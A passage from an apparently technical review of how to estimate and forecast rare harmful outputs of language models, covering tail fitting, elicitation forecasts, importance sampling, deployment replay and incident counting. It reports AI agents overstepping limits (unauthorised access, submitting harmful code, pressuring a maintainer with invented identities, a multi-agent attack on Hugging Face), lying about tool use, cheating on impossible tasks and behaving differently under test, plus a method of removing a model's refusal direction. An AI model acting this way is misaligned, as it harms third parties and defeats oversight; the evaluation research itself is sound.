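Zhou compared the six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. One of these 30 comparisons seemed to show a real difference in shape. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had nearly equal means and TVaRs, but their estimates of ξ differed by 0.139, and the intervals did not overlap. An analyst who had tried only that threshold could have published the difference as a finding.

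Zhou rejected it because the estimates were unstable. In a wider scan that began at the 70th percentile, each model's estimates had a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.19, more than the 0.10 difference the study was designed to detect.

The rejection is less clear-cut than it looks. Zhou states that Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 at both the 95th and the 99th percentile, but the reported values are 0.008 at the 97th and −0.004 at the 99th, only 0.012 apart. The 0.05 tolerance is also strict for a sample of this size. Even if the tail followed a GPD exactly with ξ near 0, sampling noise would move a model's estimate by more than 0.05 about 30% of the time, so at least one of two models would fail about half the time. The two models also still differed by 0.095 at the 99th percentile, just below the required 0.10.

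The final comparison uses the 99th percentile, which Zhou chose afterwards because it was the only threshold where all four models passed the checks on fit and stability. But 30,000 completions leave only about 300 exceedances there, fewer than the study's minimum of 500. By the formula, an analyst with samples of 300 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. The analyst also cannot apply the stability check in full, because no threshold lies two percentile points higher. At the 95th percentile, the sample is almost large enough, but at least one model fails a check.

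A more flexible curve might ease this conflict. Papastathopoulos and Tawn (2011), in *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation*, add a parameter that changes the body of the distribution without changing its tail behaviour. The analyst can then use a lower threshold, and the estimates depend less on which threshold is chosen. Zhou's protocol uses only the standard GPD.

The study is good evidence that a careless analysis can find differences in tail shape that aren't there. Only one of the six pairs of models was similar enough in mean and TVaR to test whether their tails have the same shape, so the study is weak evidence that they do. It also covers only one dataset and four fairly small models. No real data have yet produced a difference that passes every check, so the evidence that the protocol can recognise one comes from simulations. Nobody appears to have published a replication.

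### When the score measures surprise

Zhou also rescored the same completions with a measure that has no upper limit. A judge model, Qwen2.5-3B, computed each completion's negative log-likelihood, which is −log of the probability the judge gave each token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the completion. Text with unlikely words therefore scores high.

The GPD fitted these scores even worse. The Anderson–Darling test rejected it for every model at every threshold tested (the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles), with p-values of at most 0.02. The table compares the estimates of ξ for the two scorers.

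| Model | Toxicity score, above 95th percentile | Logit of toxicity score, above 99th | Negative log-likelihood, above 95th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 | −0.35 (rejected) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 (rejected) | −0.06 | −0.12 (rejected) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 (rejected) | −0.10 | 0.02 (rejected) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 (rejected) | −0.18 | 0.13 (rejected) |

Mistral-Nemo appears to have the heaviest tail in two of the columns and the lightest in the other, while the pattern is reversed for Qwen. An analyst who ignored the failed tests could conclude that either model has the worse extremes.

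The high-scoring completions that Zhou prints are odd but harmless. One is a stub with a stray end marker, another switches to JavaScript in the middle of a football newsletter, and a third gives unnatural instructions about fonts and characters. Zhou suggests that the tail mixes different kinds of text, so no single GPD can describe it, even after a transformation. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026) uses a similar effect to choose how many documents to give a language model. It fits a GPD to the lowest similarity scores between a query and the documents, and takes a poor fit as a sign that relevant documents are still mixed in with the irrelevant ones.

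This result may also apply to outlier detectors, although Zhou doesn't make the connection. Negative log-likelihood measures how unexpected a text is, so it closely resembles the surprisal that Hyndman and Frazier use as an outlier score. If the two behave alike, fitting a GPD to the outlier scores of language-model outputs could fail even with 30,000 outputs and no selection.

That inference has gaps. The judge's score is a per-token average, whereas a surprisal would use the probability of the whole text or of its features. A test with about 1,500 exceedances can also reject a slightly wrong GPD that is good enough for a rough forecast, and Zhou did not measure the forecast error.

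### Tails of reward models

Researchers had already studied the tails of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses training that maximises this score but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. It proves that if the score's errors have a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty and be no more useful than before. The proof uses a model whose answers score above t with probability c/t. This raises the average score by about c, while the penalty shrinks to zero as t grows, because extreme scores were not very rare under the original model.

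To test whether real reward models produce scores with heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the largest values by a threshold and averages the logarithms of the results. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should settle at ξ as the threshold changes. It did not settle for 16,000 texts generated by Llama-7B-chat and scored by the reward model Starling-7B, and the scores looked roughly normal. The result was less clear when the same reward model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails.

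Zhou considers this consistent with the toxicity results on the logit scale and notes that these rewards had no ceiling to distort the estimates. But the two studies define a heavy tail differently. Kwa and colleagues include any tail that declines more slowly than every exponential. A lognormal distribution meets that definition even though its ξ is 0, so an estimate of ξ near zero doesn't rule out the problem they describe.

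"Heavy tail" can have the opposite meaning for bounded scores. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1, which corresponds to a strongly negative ξ in the GPD. Their tail estimates varied widely across 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers to each. Zhou's data contain one completion per prompt, so each fitted tail may combine different tails from many prompts. Prompts could be fitted separately, but Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimates are noisy with fewer than 50 answers per prompt and unreliable when the scores have several peaks.

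A light tail also doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring answers are correct. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses systems that generate N answers and return the one with the highest reward. Suppose the rewards of correct and incorrect answers both follow normal distributions, which have light tails. If correct answers average 1 point more but incorrect ones have a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1, the best incorrect answer scores as high as the best correct one at N ≈ exp(1² / (2 × 0.25²)), or about 3,000 answers, and a much smaller sample would give no sign of this.

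Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for such failures in 65 combinations of reward model and task. In six, all involving code generation, answers with scores in the top eighth were correct less often than answers in the whole pool. One of the six used a Starling-7B model, though perhaps not the version that Kwa and colleagues tested. Returning the program it scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

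Gui and colleagues also tried to predict where limiting N would help. The spread of the highest scores predicted this with an AUROC of only 0.36, worse than guessing, while a measure that used correctness labels for the top-scoring answers reached 0.98. Similarly, an auditor probably cannot tell from the distribution of severity scores whether the highest-scoring outputs are harmful, so reviewers have to label some of them.

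Rescaling can also hide large differences in harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits and losses have heavy tails. If developers rescale its reward to a fixed range, the agent has no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a large one. A severity score with a maximum of 1 has the same defect if two incidents both score close to 1 but one can do a thousand times as much damage as the other.

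### Averaging the tail instead

Tail value at risk (TVaR) avoids the need to estimate the tail's shape. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh et al., 2023) proposes comparing models by the average quality of their worst 1% of outputs, worst 2% and so on. If one model does at least as well as another at every percentage, any risk-averse user should prefer it. In a comparison based on 5,000 samples, the language model Flan-T5 ranked near last by this method but sixth by mean win rate, a common benchmark measure that does not reflect how bad the failures are.

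Zhou recommends TVaR for the toxicity scores because ξ added no information there. TVaR averages the worst scores, so it needs no fitted curve, and it still works when scores have an upper limit. Nitsure and colleagues' statistical theory assumes bounded scores. If the scores were unbounded and ξ were above 1/2, their variance would be infinite and the average would be much less reliable.

However, TVaR describes only outcomes common enough to appear in the sample. Suppose two systems each have 10% of their outputs score above a threshold u. One has ξ = 0 and scale 1, and the other has ξ = 0.2 and scale 0.8. The worst tenth of outputs has an average score of u + 1 in both systems, so their TVaRs are identical. But in a billion outputs, the first system would almost certainly produce none above u + 30, while the second would produce about 2,250.

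To forecast such rare outputs, an auditor therefore has to estimate or assume the shape of the tail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that extrapolating the highest scores along a straight line gives forecasts that are too low when the tail is heavier than exponential.

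## Forecasts checked against larger samples

A goodness-of-fit test can show that a curve describes the tail of a sample, but not that the tail keeps the same shape beyond it. Researchers can check this by forecasting the extremes of a large sample from a small part of it and comparing the forecast with the rest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, with test sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the samples used to make the forecasts. They scored every query, so their results do not depend on which cases an outlier detector selects.

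### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The method scores queries instead of outputs. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers the query once with random sampling. A log usually contains one answer per query, so a query with p = 10^(−3) and one with p = 10^(−9) would probably both show a harmless answer there. Measuring p distinguishes them, even if the model has never misbehaved on either.

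The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure p for a random sample of m queries.
2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores, and estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries score at least as high as the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
5. Solve the line for the score that one query in n exceeds, ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

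The result, pₙ, is the forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The double logarithm removes the upper limit at p = 1, much as the logit did for Zhou's toxicity scores, so the line cannot give a probability above 1.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^(−10) and the highest is 10^(−8). Their scores are −3.14 and −2.91, so queries that are ten times rarer score about 0.22 higher. Among 100,000 queries, the highest score should rise by two more steps of 0.22, to −2.47, which corresponds to a probability of about 8 in a million. In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by 0.8.

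A straight line on this scale is an exponential tail, which is a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) with the shape ξ fixed at 0. Ten scores are too few to estimate ξ, since the standard error would be about 0.3. Fixing ξ avoids the unstable shape estimates of the previous section, but the forecast then depends on the tail being exponential. Jones and colleagues motivate this assumption by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which a model's error falls as a power of the compute used. They argue that drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest resembles adding optimisation steps. This is only an intuition, so the case for the method depends on how well its forecasts perform.

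### How accurate the forecasts were

The first set of tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the answer, which takes only one pass through the model to compute. This makes large tests practical but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

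The second set concerned misaligned actions. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives an assistant, and put 107 multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One answer to each question was an attempt to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy the model's weights elsewhere.

The table compares the straight line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores ψ instead of only the highest ten. It gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

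| Forecast quantity | Sample size | Size of the larger set | Error, straight line | Error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that make the sentence's key word likely | 100 to 1,000 | about 100,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
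| Highest probability of the misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to the misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | about 100,000 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The straight line did better than the baseline on every row. The log-normal forecasts of how many queries are likely to produce the key word got worse with larger samples, because the many ordinary queries determine the log-normal fit.

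An average error of 1.7 corresponds to missing the highest probability by a factor of 50, but the errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. An auditor with only the small sample could not tell which group a forecast belonged to. With 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5.

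The very small errors for misaligned choices are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because a forecast cannot exceed 1. If the true probability is 0.5, for example, the forecast can be at most 0.3 orders of magnitude too high. The error rose to 0.19 orders of magnitude on questions where no system prompt in the sample had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

The chance of at least one harmful output was worth forecasting separately, because it could be high even when no single query was likely to produce harm.

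In a smaller test that came closer to real misuse, the researchers put up to 10,000 queries per question to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query, and counted the answers that contained the key word. The forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the sample would not be exceeded. When the highest probability stayed below 0.5 in the sample but passed it in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. That figure covers only cases that did pass 0.5, so it does not measure how often the method raises false alarms.

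All of these test sets were small enough to evaluate directly. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but could not check this. They assumed that the sample and deployment contain the same kinds of queries, but note that real attackers adapt to the model.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum compare the same forecast with the highest score that actually occurs in deployment, and split the error into three main parts.

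Ranking noise affects every model. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 score, but it may be a 1-in-300 score in one sample and a 1-in-5,000 score in another. Its average rarity, on the logarithmic scale that the line uses, is about 1 in 1,780. The tenth-highest score averages 1 in 105, much closer to its assumed rarity of 1 in 100. The ten scores therefore span a wider range of rarity than the method assumes, which makes the line rise too quickly and the forecast too high. For a deployment 100 times larger than the sample, the average forecast equals the highest score to expect in a deployment 460 times larger than the sample.

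This bias grows as the forecast extrapolates further, which matches a pattern Jones and colleagues noticed in their forecasts. An analyst can remove the bias by changing the assumed ranks, but the random scatter remains. With a sample of 44 and a deployment of 891, the correction lowers the mean squared ranking error only from 10.4 to about 7, in units set by the steepness of the tail. No forecast that uses only the ten highest scores and adjusts to their level and spread can bring this error below 5.1.

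The second part comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too low when the tail is heavier than exponential and too high when it is lighter. A GPD with a free shape parameter can fit some of this curvature if there are enough scores.

The third part arises when the sample happens to lack a rare, risky kind of query that the deployment contains. The line is then fitted only to scores from ordinary queries, while the highest score in deployment comes from the rare kind. This can only make the forecast too low, and no choice of curve can fix it, because the sample contains no information about the missing queries.

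Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They based their risk score on the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

In one illustrated case, the researchers used the top 50 scores from a sample of 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 prompts. The forecast was about 0.05%, which was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the actual value of 3.2%. They chose this case to show a large error, and it was the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts. Still, the larger set was only about eight times the size of the sample, while an auditor may need to extrapolate a thousandfold or more.

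### A missing kind of query in numbers

In the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 queries gives a forecast of 8 in a million for the riskiest of 100,000 queries. Suppose that one query in 20,000 uses an unusual cipher, and that the model answers these harmfully half the time. The other queries follow the line exactly.

The probability that the sample contains no cipher queries is (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000, or about 95%. The deployment should contain about five cipher queries, and the chance that it contains at least one is over 99%. In most cases, therefore, the forecast for the riskiest query is 8 in a million when the true value is 50%, so the forecast is about 66,000 times too low.

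The forecast for the expected number of harmful outputs is too low by a similar factor. An analyst who extended the line would expect one harmful output in about 15,000 deployments of this size, but the five cipher queries alone produce 2.5 per deployment on average.

If the sample does contain one cipher query, its score, for p = 0.5, lies so far above the other nine that the fitted line predicts a probability above 99.9%. One query can therefore make the same system look almost certain to fail instead of almost perfectly safe. In either case, the ten scores would not give a reliable estimate of how often cipher queries occur.

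By the rule of three, a kind of query that is missing from a sample of 1,000 could still make up 0.3% of traffic, or 300 queries in 100,000. The sample would need about 60,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one cipher query. Extrapolation can replace a large sample only if the small one contains every kind of query that matters.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

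The encouraging forecasts and the discouraging ones come from very different queries. In the misuse tests, one model generated all the queries about a given substance from a single instruction, and the researchers divided them at random. The system prompts covered 21 domains, such as sales and medicine, in roughly equal numbers, so even a sample of 100 would probably include nearly every domain. With queries like these, a rare kind is unlikely to appear only in the larger set. Real users write in many languages and for many purposes, and some of their requests resemble almost nothing else in the log.

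The direction of the errors fits this explanation. When the tail is straight and the sample is representative, ranking noise should make most forecasts too high. Jones and colleagues found that only 34% of their forecasts of the harmful sentence's highest probability were too low. On WildChat the forecasts were too low for every model, so curvature in the tail or kinds of prompt missing from the sample must have outweighed the ranking noise.

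The comparison is indirect, since nobody appears to have run both sets of tests on the same data. Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the test on hazardous materials, because it used closed models and replicating it would have meant releasing potentially dangerous material. Their score is also based only on the first word of a reply, and its tail may differ from the tail of seriously harmful answers.

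The WildChat result is probably the better guide for monitoring data because its prompts came from users. A developer could run the same check by using a random tenth of a log to forecast the extremes of the whole log. An accurate forecast would support the straight-line extrapolation over that range, but the check would miss any kind of query too rare to appear in the log.

### Training a model to be forecastable

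Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. Their training method repeatedly divides a large set of inputs into a small sample and a larger deployment set, forecasts the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. This happened in one run without a safeguard, on a password game in which each prompt is an attempt to extract a password that the model must never reveal. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each update that would directly raise a risk score.

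With this safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60, making the typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. Training with the safeguard reduced the squared error there by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training for better performance.

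Part of the gain comes from lowering and compressing the scores. If training compresses the scores, the forecast error shrinks even when the tail is no straighter. In a harder version of the password game, the main method improved the squared error by a factor of 185. After an adjustment that removed the effect of compression, the factor was 0.20, so the forecast was worse than before training.

A gentler version limits both the compression and the overall change to the model. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, and most of this gain remained after the same adjustment. The forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 sets of WildChat prompts. Reducing the squared error by a factor of 3.2 still leaves the typical error at more than half its original size.

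Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. The password score covers only the first word of the reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later in the reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

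The method needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of training inputs, so it saves little effort for a single forecast and makes more sense for a developer who will need many forecasts from small samples. The largest trained model had 8 billion parameters. The test inputs were new but of the same kinds as the training inputs, so there is no evidence yet that training makes a model forecastable on other kinds of input.

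### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Angell and colleagues avoid extrapolating for queries they can test. Their method estimates a query's elicitation probability by making harmful answers more common and then correcting for the change. Direct sampling is very inefficient when harm is rare. If the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, a batch of 500 answers contains no harmful ones about 95% of the time, and estimating the probability to within about 10% would take around a million answers.

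The method, called importance sampling, draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To create this version, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that separates them, and partly remove it while the model writes. This weakens the model's tendency to refuse. They then estimate p from k answers as

p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(x) · P(x)/U(x)

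where h(x) is 1 if a judge model rates answer x as harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and U(x) is the unsafe version's probability.

Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. A batch of 500 answers should contain about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. In practice the weights vary from answer to answer, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. Altering the model more strongly produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven. The researchers therefore use a tenth of the queries to choose how strongly to alter the model, how far to blend it with the original, and when to switch back to the original partway through an answer.

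In tests of harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, the estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The researchers treated direct estimates from 10,000 answers per query as the true values and left out queries for which direct sampling found no harm. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about much smaller probabilities, such as the 5 in a trillion that they report for one request to Phi-4.

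Importance sampling can also miss a kind of harm. If the original model sometimes causes harm in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, a typical batch will contain no example of it and the estimate will be too low. Blending in the original model keeps such answers possible, but they may still be too rare to appear in 500 attempts.

The method also does not by itself cover queries that nobody has tested, so Angell and colleagues add a second forecast. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests and successfully predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But the test set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample, and the random split put different wordings of the same request on both sides, so the result shows more about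 new wordings than about new kinds of request.

These probabilities also differ from the prevalence of harm in deployment, because the researchers chose requests that invite harm. If one real query in 10,000 resembled these requests, and the model answered one in 1,000 of those harmfully, they would contribute one harmful output per ten million queries. This calculation requires the share of such requests in real traffic, which a benchmark does not provide.

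A developer can estimate prevalence more closely by drawing a random sample of logged queries, estimating p for each and averaging the results. This method uses the near misses that simple counting discards, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. The average will still be too low in most samples if a few very rare queries cause most of the harm.

These methods require access to the model as well as its logs. Importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues use it, requires the model's weights to create the unsafe version and compute the probabilities. The straight-line forecast requires the model's word probabilities or many fresh answers to each query. An outside auditor who receives only a log has one answer per query, and cannot tell from a harmless answer whether the model would answer that query harmfully once in a hundred times or once in a billion.

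## Rates from deployed systems and random audits

Developers can estimate how common a misbehaviour is by counting it in a large sample of ordinary use, without fitting a tail distribution. This works for uncommon behaviour as long as it appears in the sample. The count depends on what reviewers treat as one event and on how many cases they never saw.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to make such counts before a new model reaches users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. The method has five steps:

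1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Let a grader, a model with written instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, label every reply. The share it labels is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare.

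The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models, dated August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It left out business customers, the coding product and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for the model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked a model whether conversations came from tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, conventional tests will underestimate its rate of harmful outputs.

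Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have changed since. The researchers replayed about 120,000 internal coding sessions, using a second model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model mistook the replay for the real session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

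### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports that its forecasts have a median error of a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The rates that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4 agree with this. Across the 20 behaviours, the median error is a factor of about 1.5 and the largest is a factor of 21. The table gives rates for six of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

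| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

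The forecast for lying about tools was impressive because it predicted that the rate would triple. But nine of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low, which is worse for a safety decision than being too high.

Forecasts and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three model releases. Much of this probably reflects stable differences between behaviours, because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism. A fairer test compares the forecasts with the assumption that rates stay the same from one model to the next. The forecasts beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better. The score gives common behaviours the most weight, so the poor forecast for fabricated facts counted heavily. The forecasts beat the assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by at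 least a factor of 1.5.

The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which separates errors in the simulation from changes in what users ask. Most of the large errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference, but no published forecast yet shows how much the fix helps.

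An outside auditor can replay public conversations instead. With 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, though WildChat came from ChatGPT users and may suit other companies' models less well.

None of these forecasts covers very rare behaviour. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The samples from the three earlier models had about 200,000 conversations each, and a behaviour that occurs at that rate would be absent from 37% of such samples. The graders also give only yes-or-no labels, so the counts do not show how severe the worst cases are.

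### A misbehaviour nobody had listed

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's release by replaying conversations from an older model that didn't do this. Their automated search found the behaviour, so the same search would have revealed it before launch. The result also shows that old conversations can bring out new behaviour.

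The paper acknowledges that this evidence is limited. The test was retrospective and covered a single behaviour, calculator hacking, which was common enough to find easily. It was also a mild deception, whereas developers worry most about unlisted harms that are both severe and rare. Even after it was found, calculator hacking was still hard to measure, since it later produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4.

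A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search would detect any that appeared at least ten times. Under these assumptions, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs in at least 1 in 35,000 conversations. At that rate, a behaviour would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples. This limit is about seven times higher than the rule of three gives, because the search needs ten examples instead of one. A new harm could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion conversations.

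### What counts as one event

Three groups of incidents from 2026 show that a count can change by orders of magnitude depending on the unit counted. All the incidents came from cybersecurity tests, so their rates do not describe ordinary use, but developers face the same counting problem in deployment logs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

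AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were not independent either, because an agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent system". Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later examined OpenAI's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier,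 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which groups about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, and four of those six affected the same organisation, according to the counts Willison (2026) quotes from the post.

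| Case | Actions | Runs or agents | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests | 19 | 10 of 122 runs | 1 declared |
| Hugging Face attack | about 17,600 recovered | about 700 agents, of tens of thousands launched | 1 |
| Anthropic tests | not counted | 6 of 141,006 runs | 3 |

Anthropic's rate is 4.3 per 100,000 when counting runs and 2.1 when counting incidents. The lower bounds of the 95% intervals differ by a larger factor, at 1.6 for runs and 0.4 for incidents. The interval for runs is calculated as if the four runs that reached one organisation were independent, although they may share a cause.

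Runs can be linked even when agents never communicate, because repeated runs of a faulty task all test the same fault. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible to solve as instructed. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt likewise made the task appear to have no permitted solution.

### Declustering and the extremal index

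Hydrologists have the same problem when a storm keeps a river above the threshold for four days, because the four daily readings all come from one flood. They therefore decluster the data before fitting a tail. In the simplest version, the analyst chooses a gap, such as three days, treats exceedances closer together than this as one cluster, keeps only the highest value in each cluster, and fits the GPD to these flood peaks.

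The extremal index, written θ, measures how strongly extreme values cluster. In a long series from a stable process, the chance that none of n scores exceeds a high level x is approximately

P(X ≤ x)^(nθ)

so the highest score behaves as if there were only nθ independent observations. If extremes do not cluster, θ is 1. Otherwise 1/θ is the average number of exceedances in a cluster at very high thresholds, and analysts can estimate θ by dividing the number of clusters by the number of exceedances. AISI's 19 actions give 0.53 if each of the ten runs is a cluster. If all of Mythos 5's actions belong to one cluster and GPT-5.6 Sol's to another, the result is 0.11.

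Clustering changes how harmful outputs are spread over time without changing their average number. Suppose a system produces 12 a year on average. If they are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 6 in a million. If they always come in groups of 12, because one user finds an attack and repeats it, the chance is 37%. In that case, a year without harmful outputs would be weak evidence that the system had become safer.

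Ignoring clustering also makes confidence intervals too narrow. If a log contains 100 independent harmful outputs, the 95% interval for the expected number in a similar period is 81 to 122. If five users produced 20 each, the log contains only five independent events. The interval for the number of such users is 1.6 to 11.7, or 32 to 233 harmful outputs. Unequal clusters increase the uncertainty further. If one user produced 80 of the 100 outputs and twenty others produced one each, the standard error is about eight times as large as it would be if the outputs were independent.

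A single cluster gives almost no information about the rate. One observed event in a period is compatible with an expected number anywhere between 0.03 and 5.6. Counting the 700 agents or 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack does not narrow this range, because they were all part of the same attack. These counts do help show how large such an attack can become.

The time between cases is a poor guide to clusters in AI logs, because hundreds of agents can run at once and two of them may cooperate through a website that isn't prominent in either agent's log. Analysts would need to link cases by user, prompt, task, shared account or copied text. Wijk and colleagues did this by tracing messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them.

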